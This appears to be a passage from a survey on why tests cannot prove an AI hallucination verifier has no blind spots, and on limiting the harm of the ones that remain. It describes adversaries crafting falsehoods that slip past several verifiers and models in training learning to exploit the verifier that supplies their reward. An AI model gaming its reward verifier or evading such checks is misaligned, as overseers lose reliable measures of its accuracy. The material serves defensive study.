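Blum and Hardt propose announcing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. In the example, a margin of two percentage points would hide almost all the chance differences the developer exploited. In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed another way to make a test set last longer by revealing less about it. Their method compares each result on the secret test set with the result on the training data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training result. If they aren't, the developer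 sees the test result with random noise added.

An owner can also keep two sets of items: one for everyday development, and one that stays sealed until the verifier is finished. After using the sealed set to guide a repair, the owner needs new items for the next final test. New items solve only the problem of reuse, and if testers write them using the same attacks, the test is still static.

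## Can any test or proof show that a verifier has no blind spots?

No test can show that a verifier has no blind spots. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on how often it misses false statements drawn from a known distribution, and a formal proof can settle some mathematical claims. But these guarantees rest on assumptions that an adversary can try to break.

### What a test with no misses shows

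Suppose a verifier misses a share p of all false statements, and testers check n of them drawn independently at random. The chance that they see no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

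Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported a series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and use it for samples larger than 30.

If a verifier misses none of 1,000 false statements, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 misses per million. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million reliably labeled trials without a miss. If the verifier misses one statement in n trials, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

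Even a low upper limit on the false-positive rate can leave open whether a positive result is likely to be correct. *The First Positive* (2022) applies the rule to a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 trials. The true rate could be anything from zero to 3 in 13,000. Because the condition was very rare, only 1.7% of positive results would be correct at the upper end of that range, compared with all of them at the lower end.

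The n in the formula counts independent draws. Suppose the online shop's testers had drawn their 200 false descriptions at random, reworded each in five ways, and seen the verifier reject all 1,000 versions. The upper limit on the share of descriptions with at least one accepted version would be 3/200, or 1.5%, not 3/1,000, because five versions of one description are not independent draws.

### When an adversary picks the statements

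The rule of three limits the average error rate, which can be low even if the verifier accepts every false statement of a particular kind. Suppose one false statement in 500 is of that kind, and the verifier rejects all the others. A random sample of 1,000 false statements would include none of that kind with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%, and the verifier would then get a perfect score. A seller who discovered the kind of statement it misses could get every such statement accepted.

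Let D(x) be the chance that the testers draw false statement x, and M(x) the chance that the verifier accepts it. The test limits the miss rate, Σ D(x)M(x), only for statements drawn from D. An adversary can choose a different distribution, D′, that puts all its weight on one false statement the verifier always accepts. The miss rate is then 100%, however small it was under D.

The guarantee survives in a weaker form if the owner can limit the difference between D′ and D. If no false statement becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, then

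Σ D′(x)M(x) ≤ c · Σ D(x)M(x).

A limit of 0.3% rises to 3% when c is 10, and it exceeds 100% and becomes useless when c is 334 or more. Gradual changes in what honest sellers write might keep c at or below 10, but someone free to write any description can repeat a rare one thousands of times, so owners need adaptive attacks as well as random samples.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

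Software testers have a similar problem. They use fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs for another program, and watch for crashes, but a long run without a crash doesn't prove that none can happen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species a survey has missed. It treats each kind of program behavior, such as one path through the code, as a species.

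The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal a new species is

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. The reasoning is simple. Take each input in turn and pretend that it came last. It would have revealed something new only if no other input had produced the same species, and that is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

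Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had caused no crashes, and exactly one input had followed each of 447 paths. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new species, here a new path, was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a crash would count as a new species, so the same figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

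If the inputs had been independent random draws, the rule of three would have given a much lower upper limit on the crash rate after 12 hours, about 0.05 in a million. The advantage of the Good-Turing estimate is that testers can use it to see whether new behavior is still turning up, even when nothing has failed.

A related formula estimates how many species remain undiscovered: f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and f₂ was 70, which suggested about 1,430 undiscovered paths and a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimated total was about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably too high by nearly 1,000, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

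A red team could use the same formula by sorting a verifier's misses into kinds. If it had found 30 kinds, 12 of them once and six twice, the formula would give an estimate of 12 more kinds not yet found. The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts the misses.

Böhme notes that all such estimates cover only the inputs the fuzzer can generate. AFL also chooses new inputs partly based on what earlier ones revealed, so they aren't independent draws. In experiments on six programs, the estimates still became more accurate as inputs accumulated, but sudden discoveries could cause errors. Ten minutes into one run, AFL was forecast to reach 71.7% of the code by the 15-minute mark, but it reached 83.3%.

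A red team can test a verifier only on claims it can generate, which is a serious limit. In FEVER 2.0, only one team tried claims about geographic regions, and counting the other teams' discoveries could not have predicted how badly the systems would do on them.

### Guarantees from calibration

Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) presents a method that limits how often an answer contains any false claim. The method splits the answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold. It limits misses, whereas the earlier method of Li, Magesh and Veeravalli limits false alarms.

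The threshold comes from n calibration questions for which people have labeled the claims. For each question i, the method finds rᵢ, the lowest threshold from which that threshold and every higher one leave only correct claims. It then sorts these values and uses the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the share of answers that may contain an error.

The proof assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new question's value r is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks. The chance that r is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration value is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The threshold is safe for the new answer whenever r meets this condition. With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, k is 90 and the chance is 90/100.

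Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4. The share of answers without errors rose from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on general knowledge questions, and from 75% to 95% on math problems. The method kept most of the claims.

The guarantee holds only on average across questions. A system that meets a 90% target could be right on nine common subjects and wrong every time on a tenth. An answer with all its claims deleted also counts as correct, so a system can meet the target by deleting most of its claims.

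Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the exchangeability assumption fails. They calibrated the method on claims written by GPT-4 and then used it on answers from small open models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially on math problems.

They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. GPT-5-nano wrote each falsehood and kept revising it until the model judged that it might have made the mistake itself. The share of correct answers fell sharply as the proportion of falsehoods rose. Nobody had designed these falsehoods to mislead the scorer, so a determined adversary could probably do more damage.

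Adding the right proportion of falsehoods to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but many more answers came back empty. When planted falsehoods made up a quarter of the test claims but only 10% of the calibration data, the results stayed far below the target. An owner cannot know the right proportion in advance, and an adversary can change it at any time.

The exchangeability assumption can also fail without an adversary. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that a change in how a company runs its model after calibration is enough to break it, even if users keep asking the same kinds of questions.

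### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether an algorithm with unlimited time and computing power could learn to recognize a model that hallucinates. They described the problem as a game between a detector and an adversary.

The detector has a list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. Each is a set, called a language, of every statement that would be true in that world. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, as the real world, and also picks G, the set of statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

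At every step, the adversary reveals one true statement. It can repeat statements, but it must eventually reveal every true one. The detector can check whether particular statements belong to G or to any world on the list, and must then guess whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct from some step onward.

The main theorem is that a successful detector exists exactly when some algorithm could identify K in the limit from the same examples. One direction is straightforward, because an algorithm that has identified K can check the model's possible statements against K one by one and will eventually reach a false one if there is any.

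For the other direction, suppose someone has a working detector and wants to identify K. They cross out every world that lacks a statement the adversary has revealed, then run the detector on each remaining world as if it were the model's output. A world that contains a false statement counts as a hallucinating model, so the detector eventually rules it out. The first world on the list to pass both checks is K.

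Dana Angluin had already worked out in 1980 when identification is possible. Every world on the list must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that don't all appear in any smaller world on the list that lies within it. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that the collection of all regular languages, the patterns that a very simple kind of computer can recognize, fails this condition. It adds that the algorithm also needs a way to obtain the tell-tales.

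A simple example shows why detection can be impossible. Let the statements be the positive integers, and let the possible worlds be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive integers. A model that outputs every number hallucinates unless the real world is the full set.

Suppose a detector always succeeds. The adversary keeps revealing 1 until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. The detector must eventually guess this, because if the adversary never revealed anything else, the real world would be {1}. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, which it must because the real world could be {1, 2}. The adversary continues with 3, then 4, and so on forever. Every positive integer appears, so the real world is the full set and the model doesn't hallucinate. But the detector has guessed infinitely often that it does, so it hasn't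 succeeded. Asking about G or the listed worlds doesn't help, because the answers would be the same whichever world is real.

Angluin's condition leads to the same conclusion. Any finite set of positive integers has a largest member n, so it also fits inside {1, …, n}. The full set therefore has no tell-tale.

The adversary in this proof reacts to each guess, so only the whole infinite game determines which world is real. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) uses a similar strategy to defeat algorithms that are allowed to name two candidate worlds at once.

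Detection can be possible even when the list of possible worlds is long. If K consists of all the multiples of an unknown number i, the adversary eventually reveals i and never reveals a smaller number, so the detector can identify K. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly present this collection of worlds as one where detection is impossible.

The result reverses if the adversary also has to reveal every false statement, labeled as false. The detector starts by guessing that the model doesn't hallucinate, and changes its guess if it sees a statement labeled false that the model can produce. In the small case, if the real world is {1, …, n}, then n + 1 eventually appears with the label "false". The model can output that number, so the detector changes its guess and is right from then on. If the real world is the full set, no such label appears and the original guess remains right. Karbasi and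 colleagues prove that this strategy works for any countable list of worlds.

### What "in the limit" leaves out

The successful detector amounts to a test set of labeled false statements. Once it finds one that the model can produce, its verdict is certain. Until then it guesses that the model doesn't hallucinate, and no number of steps makes that guess certain. If the only falsehood the model can produce is the billionth statement the adversary reveals, all the earlier guesses are wrong. The theorem doesn't limit how long the detector takes to become correct or how often it is wrong, so the rule of three is more useful to an owner who wants to use a verifier next month.

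The detector in the game also has to decide whether a model can produce any falsehood at all, and we already know that today's language models can. A verifier instead judges one statement at a time. For future work, Karbasi and colleagues propose the more practical question of whether a detector could tell when the proportion of falsehoods exceeds a set threshold. They also leave open how many labeled falsehoods a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

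Their model assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, that the examples contain no errors, and that the detector has unlimited computing power. They argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, because a detector that fails under easy conditions should also fail under harder ones. The simplifications also make the positive result less useful in practice.

The negative result applies only to detectors that learn solely from true statements. Most verifiers compare statements with a source, search for evidence or train on labeled errors, so the theorem doesn't show that they must fail. Karbasi and colleagues think the result explains why human feedback on mistakes has been so valuable in training language models. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't measure how much the feedback helps.

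### Claims that no program can decide

A different impossibility argument relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. According to Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), Banerjee and colleagues argue that a model that could always detect its own hallucinations could also solve the halting problem.

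A language model can write "this program never stops" about any program. A verifier that always judged such sentences correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such verifier can exist.

This rules out a verifier that always reaches a verdict and is never wrong. A verifier could still avoid all misses by rejecting every claim it can't confirm, but it would raise more false alarms. The limit also has little bearing on ordinary claims. For example, anyone can check whether Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature by looking at the official list of laureates. Even for computer programs, anyone can check whether one stops within a million steps by running it.

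Researchers have had a similar exchange about whether models must hallucinate. As Karpowicz describes it, Xu and colleagues proved that no model can learn every computable function, so every model is wrong somewhere. Suzuki and colleagues replied that enough good training data can still make hallucinations statistically negligible.

An adversary can seek out hard cases, which weakens any reply based on typical claims. But a verifier can refuse to certify claims about arbitrary programs, and few users would notice. Undecidability doesn't explain most of the misses measured earlier, such as a wrong page number in a legal citation, because a careful person with the right documents could answer the questions involved.

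Karpowicz distinguishes whether an answer is true from whether evidence supports it. He argues that, in the worst case, nothing inside a model can certify that its answer is true. But a program can sometimes check whether the answer follows from a body of approved evidence, and he proves conditions under which this check is computable. He also has an impossibility theorem about how a model combines information from its components. Under the theorem's conditions, the model becomes more confident than those components justify, though its answer may still be correct.

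### Formal proof and the statement gap

Formal proof is the strongest check for claims expressible in mathematical logic. Somebody writes the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so persuasive wording has no effect on the result. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends, even though finding one can be extremely hard.

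In November 2026, this method settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the language model Claude. He posted a four-page note, but *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof itself exists only as Lean code. The code runs to 17 million lines, far more than referees could read.

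A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main public library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. The certification depends on four checks.

| What they checked | Who or what checked it | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib's statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory | The formal statement means something else |
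| The code compiles | Dozens of people, on their own computers | The code contains errors or works only for its author |
| The proved theorem is Mathlib's statement | Two independent comparison programs | The code proves a different theorem |
| The proof is valid | Several separately written proof checkers | A step is invalid and a bug in one checker hides it |

Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an author who can add a false assumption can prove anything.

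Programs can carry out three of the four checks, but the first takes human judgment. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements of the main theorems clause by clause. Three of the statements concern relatives of the zeta function and were written for this release, so fewer people have studied them. In two of these, a "less than" sign excludes genuine zeros that lie exactly on the boundary, and changing it to "less than or equal to" would make the statement false.

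A small error in a statement can also leave it true but trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum. (On the real line, "compact" means closed and bounded.) The first version is right. The second omits "nonempty" and is false, because an empty set has no point at which to reach a maximum. The third requires only that for any point y, some point x has a value at least as large, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. According to the paper, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three.

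The kernel gives some protection against the second version, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the axioms are inconsistent, but it gives none against the third, which has a valid one-line proof.

*FaithformBench* (2026) uses this difference to find bad translations automatically. It starts with mathematical steps known to be valid or invalid, then tries to prove either the translated statement or its negation. If a valid step becomes false, the translation has introduced an error. If an invalid step becomes true, the translation has silently corrected it. The method can't detect a translation that changes the meaning but keeps the truth value.

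Silent correction is the most worrying of these faults for a hallucination verifier, because the kernel would approve the corrected statement while the reader still had the false one. *LeanSide* (2026) measured how often steps in students' proofs are mistranslated. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%).

In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't match. The Lean version couldn't compile with the mistake in it, so the system corrected the mistake despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Other translations were unfaithful because the student's step was vague and the formal version claimed more than the student meant. The 19% therefore shows that translation was least reliable where the text was wrong, rather than giving a miss rate.

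### Does the blind spot only move?

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a scale of "verification autonomy levels" that classifies verifiers by what their verdicts are based on and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem | The output follows the rules |
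| L2 | Independent facts, such as known answers or measurements | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A formal test that can fully decide one property | No answer is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | No case is missing, within that domain |
| L5 | A method that works for every property | Impossible |

One of Yin's math problems shows the difference between L2 and L3. It had two solutions, 0 and 2, but a model proposed only 2. The L2 check substituted 2 into the problem, confirmed that it worked and passed the answer. An L3 check solved the equation, compared all the solutions with the model's answer and found that 0 was missing. Trying more numbers might also have found 0, but couldn't have proved that no other solutions were missing.

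Yin rules out L5 partly because of Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to almost any question about what a program does. Facts about the world and matters of taste fall outside formal methods for other reasons.

Yin mainly argues that a blind spot can move up this scale but never disappear. At L2, it lies in the answers nobody proposed. At L4, the kernel checks the proof, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one. His main example is Safe, a system in which a language model writes the theorem statements and nothing checks them.

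The claim holds for the Riemann hypothesis, which is a good test of it. After programs had checked the whole proof, people still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. The blind spot moved, but it also became much smaller, because experts had to judge a short statement instead of 17 million lines. The statement belonged to a public library, so the proof's author couldn't adjust it to suit the proof, and mathematicians can rely on the same review for later work that uses it. In *LeanSide*, by contrast, a model writes a new statement for every step. The remaining risk depends on who writes the statements and how carefully people read them, and Yin's scale doesn't measure either.

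A high level on the scale also doesn't make a system accurate. Yin tested a language model on 20 math problems, three times each, and it solved all 20 every time. A system that broke the problems into parts and checked them with formal tools solved 16, 15 and 13, mainly because the model sometimes broke them up incorrectly. It's also unclear whether people would apply the scale consistently. Language models that used it to classify verifiers agreed well with one another but only moderately with Yin, and he hasn't yet tested the scale with independent human raters.

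Most statements a hallucination verifier must check can't reach L3 or L4. No kernel can prove that Russia has taken control of Volnoye, because the answer depends on events, not axioms. Yin places such claims at L2 at best. Formal methods can still help with parts of a claim. If a company report gives its annual sales as the sum of four quarterly figures, a program can prove that the addition is right, but someone has to check the four figures against the company's records.

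## What limits the harm from the blind spots that remain?

No test or proof can rule out every blind spot, so a verifier's owner also has to limit the harm from errors that testing didn't find. A common precaution is to add a second verifier, which helps less the more often both verifiers miss the same statements.

### Adding a second verifier

Suppose two verifiers each miss 10% of false statements, and the owner accepts a statement only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of false statements. If the second verifier misses half of the statements that the first one misses, both miss 5%. If they miss the same statements, both miss 10%, which is no better than using one verifier.

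Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint miss rate as

m₁m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a joint rate of 5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

Fifteen open models judged the same claims. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if their misses were independent. Linear probes on the models' activations lowered the share that both accepted to 9.1%, almost entirely because each probe was more accurate than the model's written verdicts. The probes' errors were at least as correlated with each other as the errors in the written verdicts.

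Pairing models from different families did little to reduce joint misses. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the joint miss rate was only slightly lower across families (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another type, it was slightly higher. An owner choosing a second verifier should therefore consider its accuracy as well as who made it.

An owner can detect some shared misses without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give both verifiers a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". If both verifiers accept both sentences, they must have shared a miss. But if both accept the false sentence and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. Corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared misses in the written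 verdicts, depending on the dataset.

Verifiers that use different signals can cover part of each other's blind spots. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) combined semantic entropy with token probabilities. For 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the benchmark, every sampled answer had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. Token probabilities exposed many of these errors. But in 21% to 56% of the zero-entropy cases, the model was more confident than on the median correct answer, so neither signal gave a warning.

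### How much language models' errors overlap

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark has 2,458 items, each pairing a long research report or a record of a coding agent's work with one requirement, and a judge has to decide whether the work meets that requirement. The sets of items misjudged by three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% in deep research and 20.6% in agentic coding.

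These figures are low, but they don't show that the models' errors are independent. If overlap means the errors two models share as a percentage of all the errors either one makes, the models' scores imply that independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. If two verifiers each miss 10% of false statements, overlaps of 16.1% and 20.6% would mean that both miss the same 2.8% and 3.4% of false statements. Those rates are lower than the 5% in the earlier example, where the overlap is 33%, but about three times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

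The overlap figure also counts misses and false alarms together. In agentic coding, Peng and colleagues found GPT-5.4 strict and the other two models more permissive. A strict judge's errors are mostly false alarms and a permissive judge's are mostly misses, so their errors will seldom coincide. The two permissive models could still share many misses, and the average overlap wouldn't reveal it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found more overlap in errors when they compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Better verifiers may therefore have a larger proportion of their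 errors in common, even though they make fewer errors overall.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 2.2 for this panel. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

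Larger committees don't remove this problem. *SoK* (2026) proves that if each member errs with probability e and the errors have correlation ρ, adding members can't by itself guarantee a majority-vote error rate below ρe.

Comparing verifiers in pairs also can't show how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three verifiers each miss 10% of false statements, and each pair misses 5% in common. The three might all miss the same 5%, or they might have no misses common to all three. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and the models were solving problems rather than checking claims, but the result suggests that estimates based on pairs can understate how often a whole group of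 verifiers fails together.

### The same mistake in independently written programs

Software engineers had the same hope for programs. If several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides the output, one team's mistake should do no harm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

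Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But 1,255 of the inputs made more than one program fail, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The specification was clear on this point, and the researchers suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

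In *N-version Design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the same data that a two-out-of-three vote would still fail about 19 times less often than an average single version. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. The gain was also hard to predict, ranging from 7-fold to 92-fold with no steady trend as Littlewood and colleagues removed the least reliable versions.

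Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one small program and may not extend to others. They say it shows that calculations assuming independence can overstate the method's reliability, not that the method is useless.

### When someone is looking for a shared miss

Low overlap on ordinary errors is weak evidence that at least one of two verifiers will catch a statement written to mislead both. The overlap is an average over errors that happen to occur, but an attacker can search for a statement that both accept. Two verifiers might jointly miss only one ordinary falsehood in 10,000 and still both accept every falsehood with a particular kind of vague wording. Two fact-checkers built on unrelated models can also both be misled if they retrieve the same planted page.

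Attacks on image classifiers show that combining defenses may not be enough. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations, two of defenses designed to work together and one of three independent defenses. An attacker who adapted to each combination defeated all three with small changes to the images.

A diverse committee of models can still make an attack harder. The seven-model committee described earlier greatly reduced the success of attacks on model judges. In preliminary experiments reported in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, committees drawn from one model family reduced it much less.

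### More checks, more false alarms

Requiring every verifier to accept a statement also rejects more true statements. Suppose each of two verifiers misses 10% of false statements and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, and their false alarms are independent. Among 900 true statements, the pair raises about 88 false alarms, compared with 45 for one verifier. Among 100 false statements, the pair catches five more than one verifier would if half of each verifier's misses are shared, and nine more if the misses are independent. Verifiers with independent errors therefore miss fewer false statements together than verifiers whose errors overlap, but they raise more false alarms.

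Replacing a weak verifier with a stronger one can also cause correct answers to be rejected. In Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, GPT-4.1 caught more than 90% of a small model's wrong answers to hard math problems. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected more than a tenth of the correct ones.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains that each additional check tends to help less because the errors that survive several checks are the ones most likely to pass the next. In his example, half of the answers are initially correct, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers accepted after five checks would be correct. With the correlation, the figure is 95.3% after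 five checks and 98.2% after ten. If some errors pass every check, adding more checks will not remove them.

That example assumes the checks never reject a correct answer. Once Han drops this assumption, extra checks can eventually make the accepted answers worse. This happens when wrong answers that nearly always pass are more common than correct answers that nearly always pass, because further checks then remove correct answers faster than they remove the remaining wrong ones.

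### Random audits

Human experts can catch errors that every automated verifier misses, but few owners can afford to have them check everything. Random audits can still deter people from submitting falsehoods. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose a seller on the online shop gains g from a false description that nobody audits and loses L if an audit catches it. If the shop audits a share q of descriptions and its auditors never miss, the seller's expected gain from lying is

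(1 − q)g − qL.

If a shop audits a fraction q of its descriptions, and a seller who lies gains g when the description isn't audited and loses L when it is, lying loses money on average when q is above g / (g + L). With a gain of $100 and a penalty of $900, the threshold is 10%. A seller who lies makes an average of $50 when the shop audits 5% of descriptions and loses an average of $50 when it audits 15%.

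Real auditors miss some of the false descriptions they examine. If they catch a share d of them, the threshold rises to g / (d(g + L)). With d at 60%, the shop would have to audit about 17%. A d of 60% is plausible, since the specialists in the DeepFact study labeled only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly when working alone.

The shop also has to keep auditing even if the threat has made every seller honest and the audits find nothing, because lying becomes profitable again as soon as the audits stop. It must also pick descriptions in a way that sellers can't predict.

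Deterrence depends on the penalty, and a seller with a deposit, a contract or a reputation has something to lose. For an anonymous attacker who can open a new account after each failure, L is close to zero, so the threshold approaches 100% and the shop would have to audit nearly everything.

The threat of an audit doesn't deter a training process, because audits change training only if their findings affect the reward. A developer can subtract a penalty for each falsehood the auditors find, which discourages falsehoods of that kind. But the auditors are then part of the verifier that supplies the reward, and training can still favor falsehoods they miss.

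Even where audits don't deter anyone, they measure errors that the verifier's own statistics leave out. Rajput and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check a small model's answers to grade-school math problems, replaced the rejected answers with another model's, and trained the small model on the replacements. The verifier's estimate of the share of delivered answers that were wrong stayed at about 3%. The true share varied between 14% and 32%, because the training made the small model worse. This was a single run, but auditing 50 randomly chosen answers would have found an average of at least seven errors, compared with one or two if the verifier's estimate had been right.

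### Other measures and their costs

Owners can also restrict what the verifier handles, what evidence it uses and how often anyone can try to get past it.

| Measure | Blind spot it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse questions outside the verifier's competence | Confident inventions about things nobody knows | Some good answers never reach the user |
| Accept evidence only from trusted records | Planted pages and data voids | Many true claims have no record |
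| Limit repeated submissions | Rewording or resampling until a falsehood passes | Fewer chances to correct honest mistakes |
| Keep one verifier out of training | Errors that training learns to exploit | A second verifier that can't guide training |
| Report what nobody checked | Omissions and untested support | More for the reader to read and follow up |

Chauhan recommends refusing out-of-scope questions before scoring the answers, because every verifier that works from a model's output can fail on them. But the judges in his experiment mostly failed to recognize such questions, and a general filter built on a similar model could fail in the same way. A narrow list of permitted topics is more reliable. For example, the shop could let its verifier decide only claims about weight, size and battery life, and send everything else to a person.

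Limiting evidence to trusted records can work even when planted documents outnumber genuine ones, unlike filters such as GLAD. Copies of a false story have no effect, however many there are, if none is in those records. But the verifier still inherits any error in the records, whether accidental or planted. The restriction suits claims about court cases or prize winners better than claims about a battle, where the official source may be a party to the conflict.

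Limiting resubmissions reduces the number of attempts in the selection formula. If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing, cutting 50 independent attempts to three lowers the chance that any passes from 64% to 6%. The limit has to apply to each person, not just each account. A limit also doesn't stop an attacker who develops the wording on a substitute system and submits only the finished version, as in the *DECEIVE-AFC* experiments. Developers can also limit how many answers they themselves generate before keeping the one that passes.

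A verifier kept out of training can show when a model has learned to exploit the verifier that supplies its reward. *Maestro Order* (2026) suggests watching for a sudden increase in unanimous acceptance while results get worse in later use. Noticing this requires an independent measure of correctness, such as audits. The held-out verifier also has to differ from the one used in training, or both may accept the same falsehoods. It is no longer an independent check if the developer starts using its scores to choose between versions of the model.

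Reporting what nobody checked can stop readers from trusting a pass too much, although it doesn't reduce the miss rate. For example, a legal tool might report that a cited case exists but that nobody has checked whether it supports the argument. A lawyer then knows to read the opinion, which would have exposed the problem with *Blackwell v. Eskin*. The notice helps only if the lawyer reads it and follows up. It also shows attackers which checks are missing, although an owner who follows Kerckhoffs's principle should already assume that attackers know this.
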